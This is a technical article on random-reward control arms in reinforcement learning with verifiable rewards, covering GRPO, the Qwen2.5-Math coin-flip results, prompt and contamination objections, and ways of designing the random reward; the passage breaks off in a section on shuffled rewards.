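# Random-reward control arms in reinforcement learning: testing whether a rising reward curve shows that the verifier works

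## What a rising reward curve is taken to show, and how a random-reward arm tests it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on rewards from a verifier, a program or another model that checks responses automatically. For arithmetic, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one; for code, it runs the generated program against tests. People who train models this way usually plot average reward against training steps, and when the curve rises they tend to conclude that the model is learning something from the verifier. A random-reward control arm is a second run, identical to the first except that its rewards carry no information about correctness. If the model improves there too, the rise in the first run was weak evidence that the verifier works.

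### One problem, one update

A model might be asked, "What is the last digit of 7 to the power 4?" The answer is 1, since 7⁴ is 2401. The model writes several responses, called rollouts, which can differ because sampling involves chance. Four rollouts might end in 1, 9, 1 and 7. The verifier extracts each final answer, compares it with the known one and gives rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. It does not check the working, so a rollout that reaches 1 by bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

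A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The score is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S_r}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad S_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar{r})^2}$$

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the other two symbols are the group's mean and standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works through the same case. If only one of the four rollouts is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the standard deviation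 is zero and GRPO sets every advantage to zero, so the rewards for that problem don't push the model in either direction.

The algorithm applies each rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. It then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lower it for tokens in rollouts with negative advantages. Clipping, a rule GRPO inherits from an older algorithm called PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set proportion from its old value. The cycle then repeats with the next problems, often for hundreds of steps.

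GRPO shifts a model's probabilities according to a list of numerical rewards. The formula has no term for whether the mathematics is correct, so it works the same way when coin flips determine the rewards.

### The inference from the curve

The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under test. The training pool is the set of problems the model trains on, and the reward curve shows the average reward of its rollouts on those problems at each training step. A held-out set consists of problems that the reinforcement learning never used. The model may still have seen these problems or their answers in its pretraining data. Researchers call this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces some benchmark gains under uninformative rewards to answers memorized this way. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It affects details such as the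 order of the problems and which rollouts the model produces, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different results.

A random-reward arm tests the inference that a rising reward curve means the model is learning from the verifier. This inference is good only if curves seldom rise without an informative verifier, and several other things can make them rise.

The update rule may favour some responses whatever the rewards are. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Rewards* that clipping can amplify behaviour that is already highly probable under the base model, even when the rewards carry no information. Accuracy then rises if that behaviour tends to produce right answers. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also find that clipping under such rewards makes a model's outputs more deterministic, but they report that this alone is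 not enough to improve performance. The mechanism is therefore disputed, but both papers start from gains produced by uninformative rewards, which weakens the inference from a rising reward curve to a working verifier.

A more mundane cause of a rising reward curve is that the model learns the expected answer format. A verifier that looks for the answer inside a box gives no reward for a correct answer written elsewhere. Suppose a base model solves 60% of the problems but boxes only two-thirds of its answers. Its average reward starts at 0.40 and rises to 0.60 once it learns to use the box every time, even if its mathematics doesn't improve. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that he had set aside most earlier puzzling results by accepting that much of small-scale open-source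 RLVR was to some extent about formatting.

Reward can also rise because the model memorizes answers. A training pool is finite, so a long run repeats the same problems several times. The model can learn that 7⁴ ends in 1 without learning a method that would work for 7⁶.

Finally, the starting score may be too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a project page from the *Spurious Rewards* group, reports that changing the prompt, without any training, gave Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B a 19.4% improvement over Qwen's default prompt on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. If an experimenter measures the base model with the weaker prompt, the score can rise a great deal during training just because the model recovers an ability it already had.

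### What the random-reward arm can falsify

The random-reward arm uses the same base model, problems, prompts, algorithm and number of steps as the true-reward arm (the run trained on the verifier's rewards), but replaces the verifier's rewards with random ones. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) the random reward is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and Mao and colleagues likewise flip an independent fair coin for each rollout. An inverted reward, which gives 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, is not a random reward, because it depends on correctness as much as the true reward does.

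If the coin gives the four earlier rollouts, which ended in 1, 9, 1 and 7, rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The update then makes one correct rollout less likely and the one that ended in 9 more likely. But the expected advantage of each rollout is zero, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and each rollout has the same chance of being rewarded. Most people would therefore expect such a run to produce no systematic change in the model.

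The reward in a random-reward arm doesn't depend on the model's answers, so its curve stays flat, at around 0.5 for a fair coin, however good or bad the model becomes. To compare this arm with the true-reward arm, the experimenter still has to run the verifier, record its score for each rollout and keep that score out of the training. This score, called the logged correctness, is the same as the reward in the true-reward arm, so its curve can be compared across the two arms.

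Mao and colleagues prove that a reward set by an independent coin flip carries no information about whether the model's answer is correct. Given the problem and the training so far, the mutual information between the reward and the rollout's correctness is zero. Their proof compares two random-reward runs that have the same coin flips and sampling draws but different verifiers. The runs produce the same rollouts, receive the same rewards and make the same updates at every step, because no step uses the verifier's output. The proof also requires every training decision to be independent of the verifier, a condition that is easy to break in practice. An experimenter who watches the logged correctness and stops the run at its peak breaks it, because the verifier's output then affects when training ends.

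The random-reward arm tests the claim that this base model, under this set-up, needs informative rewards to produce such a rise. If logged correctness also climbs in that arm, the claim is false, and the true-reward arm's reward curve is poor evidence that the verifier works. The verifier may still be good. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 with true ones. The true rewards were sound, since they came from known correct answers, but the rise in score was poor evidence of that.

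If the random-reward arm stays flat, the update rule is an unlikely explanation for the rise in the true-reward arm. So is a mismeasured starting score, since both arms start from the same wrong number. But two other explanations remain. A true reward can teach a model to box its answers or to memorize the answers to a small pool of repeated problems, while a random reward can teach neither. In both cases the true-reward arm rises and the random-reward arm stays flat, yet the model may be no better at mathematics. A flat random-reward arm also doesn't show whether the verifier rewards the right thing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) characterizes conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls.

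### Putting a number on the evidence

A rising reward curve is evidence that the verifier works only to the extent that a rise is more likely with a working verifier than with rewards that carry no information. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the odds after seeing the curve. The random-reward arm estimates the second probability, which the true-reward arm does not. An experimenter who omits the random-reward arm and trusts the curve is in effect assuming that this probability is close to zero.

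The figures below are invented. In this example, the reward curve rises in 90% of runs with a working verifier, and the reader initially gives this verifier a 50% chance of working.

| Random-reward runs that rise | Ratio for a rising curve | Belief after a rise | Ratio for a flat curve | Belief after a flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 53% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

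If 80% of random-reward runs rise, a rise in the true-reward arm increases the reader's confidence that the verifier works only from 50% to 53%, which hardly justifies the run. A curve that failed to rise would have been more informative, but as evidence against the verifier. If only 10% of random-reward runs rise, the same rise in the true-reward arm is strong evidence that the verifier works. The true-reward curve looks identical in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart from that curve alone.

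The gain from random rewards varies with the base model, and can vary between two stages of the same model, so experimenters can't look it up. Mao and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with saved copies released from throughout its training, on synthetic arithmetic. At the end of pretraining, true rewards brought a mean gain of 79.5 percentage points on held-out problems, and random rewards a mean gain of 4.3. After only five billion further tokens of training on a more curated mixture, the mean gain from random rewards was 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, so an experimenter who used the figure from a neighbouring checkpoint could be badly wrong.

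The ratio also covers only the case where the rewards carry no information. A verifier can fail in other ways, such as by rewarding long answers or a particular kind of wrong answer. Those rewards carry information of the wrong sort, and the reward curve may well rise in nearly every run. Random-reward runs can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Older controls of the same kind

Epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers used this kind of control well before RLVR. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, proposed using negative controls to detect confounding and bias in observational studies. A negative control repeats an analysis where no causal effect is possible. For example, if people who had a flu vaccine also die less often in road accidents, they probably differed from the unvaccinated to begin with. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016),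 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels. One network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures with either true or random labels, but its accuracy on new pictures was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about the level of guessing among ten classes, after training on random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied a similar control to probes, small models that researchers train to read a property such as part of speech out of a language model's internal representations. They gave each word a random tag, trained the probes on those tags as well, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0. A more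 flexible probe scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3, but 92.8 on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

Zhang and colleagues kept each picture's random label fixed throughout training, so the network could memorize it, and it began to fit the labels after several passes through the data. A random-reward arm instead flips a new coin for every rollout, which leaves no fixed label to memorize. A rise in logged correctness must therefore come from something other than the rewards, such as what the base model could already do or information in the prompt.

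Research in the older fields also shows how such controls can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a random-tag task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that Hewitt and Liang's method assumes the representations don't help with a random task, and so attributes the whole score to the probe. In epidemiology, a later paper also called *Negative controls* warns that the main result may be unbiased even when the control result is biased, and that a control may look unbiased because two biases cancel. Similarly, in RLVR, the true-reward arm could rise because its verifier works while the random-reward arm rises because of a quirk in the update rule. A guidance paper, *Negative controls and how to use them*, asks investigators to name the sources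 of bias and their expected direction in advance. In an RLVR experiment, researchers would state before starting either arm which rival cause the random rewards are meant to detect and how large a rise would count as evidence of it.

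## How Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained on coin flips

Most discussions of random-reward arms go back to one experiment, which Shao and colleagues posted in June 2025 and published in revised form at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards, using problems from DeepScaleR, a public mathematics collection. At each step the algorithm drew 64 problems and sampled 16 rollouts for each. A run took about a day on eight GPUs.

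The group measured progress by giving the model one attempt at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, using Qwen's default prompt. The base model scored 49.4%. After 300 steps the scores had risen as follows.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | its answer matches the known answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
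| Incorrect label | its answer matches that most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards beat the format reward by 7.6 points. If the gain depended only on how much information the reward carries about correctness, random rewards would have come last, with no gain. The incorrect-label result is less surprising, because those labels do carry information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right value, so a rollout that matches one may contain largely correct reasoning.

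The random-reward arm also improved more slowly. At step 150 it had reached 65.0%, while the true-reward arm had reached 78.2% and had almost finished rising. The gap narrowed from 13.2 points at step 150 to 7.7 points at step 300, though a little of that change may be due to the later figures being smoothed over ten steps. Stopping both runs halfway would have made the verifier look considerably more useful. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same series, took about 100 steps to start improving under random rewards.

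Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, which could not have taught it any mathematics. MATH-500 was a held-out test, so a model that had merely memorized its training problems should not have improved on it. Someone who trained the model only with true rewards and checked it on MATH-500 would have followed good practice and still seen no sign that most of the rise could happen without a verifier.

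### A newer exam and other models

Rewards other than true ones helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B less on a newer test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a hard competition for high-school students, and each year's benchmark has 30 questions. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts per question. On the 2024 exam, the model gained 15.3 points with true rewards, 10.3 with format rewards, and 10.2 with either incorrect labels or random rewards. On the 2025 exam, which was released after the model, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards produced changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

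The 2024 exam has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, so the true reward's lead of 5.1 points amounts to about a question and a half. The contrast between the years is still suggestive. Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining. That would leave less to bring out for what they call spurious rewards, which have little, no or even negative correlation with correctness. The contamination objection, discussed below, starts from the same contrast.

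The experiments also covered eight other models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of OLMo-2. Both OLMo models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved substantially only with true ones. The Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The large gain from coin flips was therefore specific to the Qwen2.5-Math models and should not be expected of Qwen models in general.

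Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the main model that had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward, including the true one. Shao and colleagues conjecture that its earlier training had used up the available gains. A flat random-reward arm on such a model is little evidence that the verifier works, because the true-reward arm is flat too.

Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried two published training methods on all ten models. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other method trains on a single worked problem. Both raised the scores of Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did little for the rest. But the group's single-problem run on Qwen2.5-7B reached only 54.8% on MATH-500, against 71.2% for the checkpoint that the method's inventors had released. The group attributed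 the gap to a term it had left out of the training objective, so a method may fail to transfer partly because of how someone else set it up.

The paper's 2025 version recommends testing new rewards on several model families, and the 2026 version also recommends spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls. The 2025 abstract referred to eliciting "strong mathematical reasoning". The 2026 abstract is blunter, adding that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

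### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math already did before training and that random rewards might make more frequent. Gains that come from making an existing behavior more frequent are called elicitation. The team found that the model had a habit of writing Python. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then the result the program would print, 10.816653826391969, and then the exact answer, 3√13. The model could not run the program, so it had generated the printed result as text, correct to many decimal places.

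The base model did this in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses. It got 60.9% of those right and only 28.0% of the responses without code. The two figures account for the base score:

$$0.650 \times 60.9 + 0.350 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$$

During training, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps under the other rewards, and more gradually to 95.6% under random rewards. Under true rewards, the share later fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language, which Shao and colleagues read as a sign that true rewards were teaching the model something more.

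If the accuracy of each reasoning style had stayed the same while the share of code reasoning rose from 65.0% to 95.6%, the overall score would have reached about 59.5%, accounting for about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. This is an approximation, since the problems on which the model switched styles may not be typical of either group. But it suggests that code reasoning explains a large part of the gain, though probably not all of it.

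Their experiments also support this. Forcing each response to open with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. They also trained the model with a reward that checked only for the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of responses contained code, and the score improved at least as much as it had with the forced opening. Averaged over the training rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code.

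The reverse test gave a more mixed result. It combined the format, incorrect-label and true rewards with a ban on code, so a response had to meet the original condition and avoid the word "python". The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, with smaller gains on harder tests. The test didn't include random rewards, so it doesn't directly show what they would do without code. Training could also bring out at least one useful habit besides writing code. Qwen2.5-Math tends to repeat itself, and a reward that only penalized repetition raised its scores.

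Code reasoning also helps explain why the other models didn't improve. The original OLMo2-7B and the Llama models wrote no code, or none that helped. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98.0% of its responses, but only 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its responses without code. Forcing Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to start in Python cut its score from 36.8% to 15.2%. If training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, it will raise the score only when that tendency helps the model answer correctly.

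Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen a habit because of clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO moved towards whichever option was more likely at the start and a simpler algorithm did not.

### How much of the gain came from a bad prompt

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made the more basic objection that the starting score of 49.4% was too low. They compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in Qwen's own releases or in a standardized re-evaluation. They argue that in most of the papers, the low starting score makes it unclear how much the training achieved. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does under a proper evaluation.

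In the re-evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before training. The random-reward arm's final score of 70.8% is 6.5 points above that baseline. The other 14.9 points of the reported 21.4-point gain, or about 70% of it, would just make up for a poor evaluation set-up.

Shao and colleagues' appendix supports much of this. They tested the untrained model with five prompts, and its MATH-500 score varied almost as much as it did in training. The best prompt put a passage of "Lorem ipsum", dummy Latin used as filler text, before the problem, which they called a spurious prompt. Not every irrelevant passage helped, but with this one the untrained model scored 68.8%, two points below the model trained on coin flips.

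The table sets the final scores of the two arms against each of these starting scores.

| Prompt for the base model | Base score | Random-reward gain | True-reward gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 15.0 | 22.7 | 7.7 |
| Prompt from the standardized re-evaluation | 61.6% | 9.2 | 16.9 | 7.7 |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 7.6 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
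| Lorem ipsum | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 |

The last column doesn't change because the base score cancels out. If B is the base score and T and R are the final scores of the true-reward and random-reward arms, then

$$(T - B) - (R - B) = T - R$$

This is the true-minus-random difference, the final score of the true-reward arm minus that of the random-reward arm. On MATH-500, 7.7 points is about 38 problems. Chandak and colleagues quote gains of 28.8 and 21.4 points from an earlier draft of the paper, a difference of 7.4 points. An error in B changes both gains by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. The objection therefore greatly weakens the claim that random rewards add 21.4 points of ability, but has very little effect on the comparison between the arms.

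There are two reasons for caution. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without re-testing the trained models, whose scores might also have risen under a better evaluation. The difference between arms could also change if a new prompt affected one arm's final model more than the other's. Shao and colleagues repeated the training with different prompts and found that three of them, including Qwen's default and the one from SimpleRL-Zoo, led to similar final performance. This fits the view that a poor prompt mainly lowers the starting score and that training makes up the loss.

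Answer formatting doesn't seem to explain the whole prompt effect. The evaluation could read an answer from 78.9% of responses with Qwen's default prompt and only 72.1% with "Math Problem:", yet the score with "Math Problem:" was 6.4 points higher. The prompt from the standardized re-evaluation had the highest share of readable answers, 93.1%, but scored 7.2 points below Lorem ipsum. The prompts must have changed how the model solved the problems as well as how it presented the answers.

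*Reasoning or Memorization?* reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It repeated the MATH-500 training and again found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, with little or no benefit for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The untrained Qwen model did much better when the paper removed the official chat template, the fixed text that marks out the user's question and the model's reply. The paper concluded that most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was adaptation to the template, because the trained model ended up near the score that the untrained model could already reach without one.

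### Whether the model had already seen the test

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the untrained model's strong performance on MATH-500 mainly to contamination. MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, and its problems and solutions are available online, so they may well have been in the pretraining data.

The paper checked this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the question, which stops before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. Given the same text, Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

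The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Given the same partial MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.0%. It is hard to see how a model could answer more than half of the incomplete MATH-500 problems without having encountered them before.

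This fits well with the gains from random rewards, which were 21.4 points on MATH-500, 10.2 on AIME 2024 and at most 4.5 on AIME 2025. MATH-500 is the easiest of the three, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Comparing the two AIME exams gives better evidence because they have the same format and are aimed at the same students, though each year has only 30 questions.

The audit shows that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, but not that random rewards raised the score by bringing out those memories. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* offers some evidence that they did. It tracked perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. During training with spurious rewards, the contaminated model's perplexity fell on the answers and rose on the questions, which is roughly what one would expect if training had given the model a shortcut to memorized answers. The paper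 also counts format-only and deliberately wrong rewards as spurious, so its evidence isn't specific to coin flips.

The two explanations may overlap. Some of the solutions that Qwen produced from partial problems contained Python code, so code reasoning could be part of what the model had memorized. But some of Shao and colleagues' examples don't look like recall. On a published problem that asks for 999 in base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a program and answered 4323 instead of 4343. When they changed the number to 1000, 998 and 100, the model got all three right. Memorized answers would produce the opposite pattern. When they rephrased the question as a puzzle about counting objects, the model stopped using code, so its use of code may depend on familiar wording even if its answers don't. Shao and colleagues present these few cases as illustrations.

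### Training on problems that nobody had published

Training on new problems is a cleaner test of the contamination account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* did this with RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step expressions, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation in each case.

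They had to change the true reward to make this work. The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so a reward that demanded an exact match would hardly ever be given. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, they used

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns 1. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, it earns about 0.75. If it gives 110, it earns 0.45, because the first penalty has reached its maximum but the relative error is only 10%.

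With this reward the model improved steadily and surpassed the base model's best result from 16 attempts at each problem. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any improvement was marginal and faded as the calculations lengthened from five steps to ten. Inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, since a strong model should have improved on the new problems too.

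The conclusion that coin flips can help only where the answers have leaked goes a little too far, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. Its long calculations with awkward decimals give a model few chances to benefit from choosing a better method or writing a program it can't run. The paper's own explanation is that training strengthens responses to which the model already gives high probability, and that ten-step calculations have few of these. A task could lack such responses because it is new or because it is difficult. The experiment does show convincingly that coin flips don't help Qwen on this task.

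Mao and colleagues have the best evidence that random rewards can help models other than Qwen2.5-Math. In their experiments, OLMo-2 improved on newly generated arithmetic word problems modelled on a well-known set of school problems. The model can't have memorized the answers, though it may have been familiar with the type of problem. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve checkpoints trained on the curated mixture.

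Another experiment replaced the problems with strings of random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint on them, again with random rewards. One version kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The checkpoint started at 20.5% on held-out problems. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5%. Without it, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem for the model to remember, so leaked answers alone can't explain the best run. That run shows that a large rise is possible, but not what usually happens.

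They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On programming problems and questions about invented facts, random rewards also produced larger gains at later OLMo-2 checkpoints. OLMo-3-7B also showed large gains at a later point in its training, but the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B improved substantially only with true rewards.

The starting model clearly matters, and one experiment isolates its effect. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the switch to the curated mixture, each generated a set of responses. Both checkpoints were then trained on both sets, with identical random rewards.

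| Responses came from | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint | Mean gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, although both learners trained on the same responses and rewards. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the accuracy of a model's responses, since a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward by accident. That may explain why the later checkpoint's responses worked better for both learners, but it can't explain why the learners differed on the same responses. Mao and colleagues allow that the change could be shallow, with the model learning to produce correct answers more reliably. That would still be elicitation, but of a general skill rather than leaked answers.

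Chen and colleagues also argue that their training data does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, because none of their datasets appears among its listed training sources. This is reassuring about the training problems, but it doesn't settle whether a test such as MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen2.5-Math's training data. They note that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

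*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, considers the dispute between clipping, contamination and model strength unresolved because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting conclusions to how well the model and the task are matched. The current evidence favours more than one cause. Leaked problems very probably contributed to the MATH-500 result, since Qwen could recite so much of the test, and the default prompt made the gain look larger, but neither explains OLMo-2's result on fresh arithmetic.

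The OLMo-2 results also show that it is risky to choose a model because it seems immune to random rewards. The finished 7B model's scores stayed flat on MATH-500, but arithmetic scores rose steeply in some of Mao and colleagues' runs from earlier checkpoints.

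## Choosing the random reward

Shao et al. and Mao et al. both flipped a fair coin to decide whether to reward each rollout. An experimenter can also weight the coin, shuffle the verifier's rewards, or copy the rewards from another run. All of these methods stop rewards from favouring the correct rollouts for a problem, but they differ in what else they change. If the control arm gets more rewards than the true-reward arm, or gets them on different problems, that could account for part of the gap between the arms.

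### How a fair coin changes the number of updates

Under GRPO, a group produces an update only if it is mixed, with some rollouts rewarded and others not. If each of N rollouts independently earns a reward with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is

$$m = 1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$$

Suppose the base model solves every problem 5% of the time and each group has eight rollouts. All eight are wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and all eight are almost never right. With the verifier's rewards, therefore, only 34% of groups contribute to an update. With a fair coin, all eight flips agree with probability 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of groups contribute. In a batch of 64 problems, the true-reward arm would use about 22 and the coin arm 63 or 64. Both arms update the model once per batch, but the coin arm's update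 uses nearly three times as many problems.

The updates also differ in how they weight individual rollouts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of each rewarded rollout in a mixed group as √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. At a 5% pass rate, about five in six of the true-reward arm's mixed groups contain a single correct rollout, which gets an advantage of 2.65 while the other seven get −0.38 each. A fair coin usually rewards about half the group, so the advantages are close to 1 and −1.

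Mao and colleagues calculate how much this matters for random rewards. The raw gradient, the direction in which one group pushes the model's parameters, is zero on average. For a fixed group size, its variance is proportional to the share of mixed groups. By that formula, a fair coin produces about three times the variance of a coin that comes up heads 5% of the time. They caution that real training departs from the formula in several ways. For example, the optimizer transforms the gradient before applying it. The calculation is still a good reason to record the share of mixed groups in both arms.

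### Weighting the coin

A coin with a fixed chance of heads can't keep rewards as common as correct answers throughout training, because the pass rate changes. Suppose the true-reward arm's pass rate starts at 5%, ends at 55% and averages 35%. A coin with a 35% chance of heads gives about as many rewards in total as the verifier, but it makes 97% of groups mixed from the first step, compared with 34% under the verifier at that step. A coin matched to the starting pass rate of 5% gives the same share of mixed groups as the verifier at first, but its share stays at 34% while the true-reward arm's climbs to 99%.

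*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) calls a random reward matched to the starting success rate a lottery. Its models had to judge whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. A model that answered "no" had to list everything that did follow, and a checker examined the list. One starting model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so in its lottery arm a correct "no" earned the usual reward with probability 0.77, whether or not the list was valid. The expected reward at the start was the same as with the checker, but better lists earned nothing extra, and under some reward schemes the two arms ended with very different results. The lottery replaced only the check on the list. An unproved "yes" still earned a fixed reward, so the overall reward depended on the model's answer. The design is therefore useful for testing one part of a reward that has several.

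A weighted coin also gives every problem the same chance of reward, whereas the verifier's pass rate varies between problems. Suppose that, in a batch of 64 problems, the model solves six of them half the time and never solves the other 58. The overall pass rate is 4.7%, close to the earlier example, but the verifier can produce at most six mixed groups. A coin with a 4.7% chance of heads would produce about 20. For a given overall pass rate, variation in difficulty always lowers the expected number of mixed groups, because m is a concave function of p. Matching the overall pass rate therefore tends to give the control too many updates.

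Giving each problem its own reward probability, based on the base model's success rate on it, would fix the count at the start of training. But it would also restore most of the verifier's information about which problems the model can solve.

The reward probability may matter less than these figures suggest. Shao and colleagues repeated their random-reward run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7, and reported similar improvements at different speeds. With 64 problems and 16 rollouts for each, a probability of 0.001 would produce about one mixed group per step, and more than a third of steps would have none. A probability of zero left the model unchanged, as expected, because every rollout then receives the same reward. These results come from one unusually responsive model. The difference in speed can also still mislead an experimenter who stops both arms after a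 fixed number of steps.

### Shuffling the verifier's rewards

A shuffled reward randomly reassigns the verifier's real scores, either within each group or across a whole batch.

In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, the true rewards give each correct rollout an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Shuffling the rewards within the group keeps these eight advantages but reassigns them among the rollouts. There are 28 equally likely ways to choose the two rollouts that get rewards. Both chosen rollouts are wrong in 15 of them, one is correct in 12, and both are correct in the remaining one, which leaves the rewards unchanged. Each rollout's advantage averages zero over the 28 choices.

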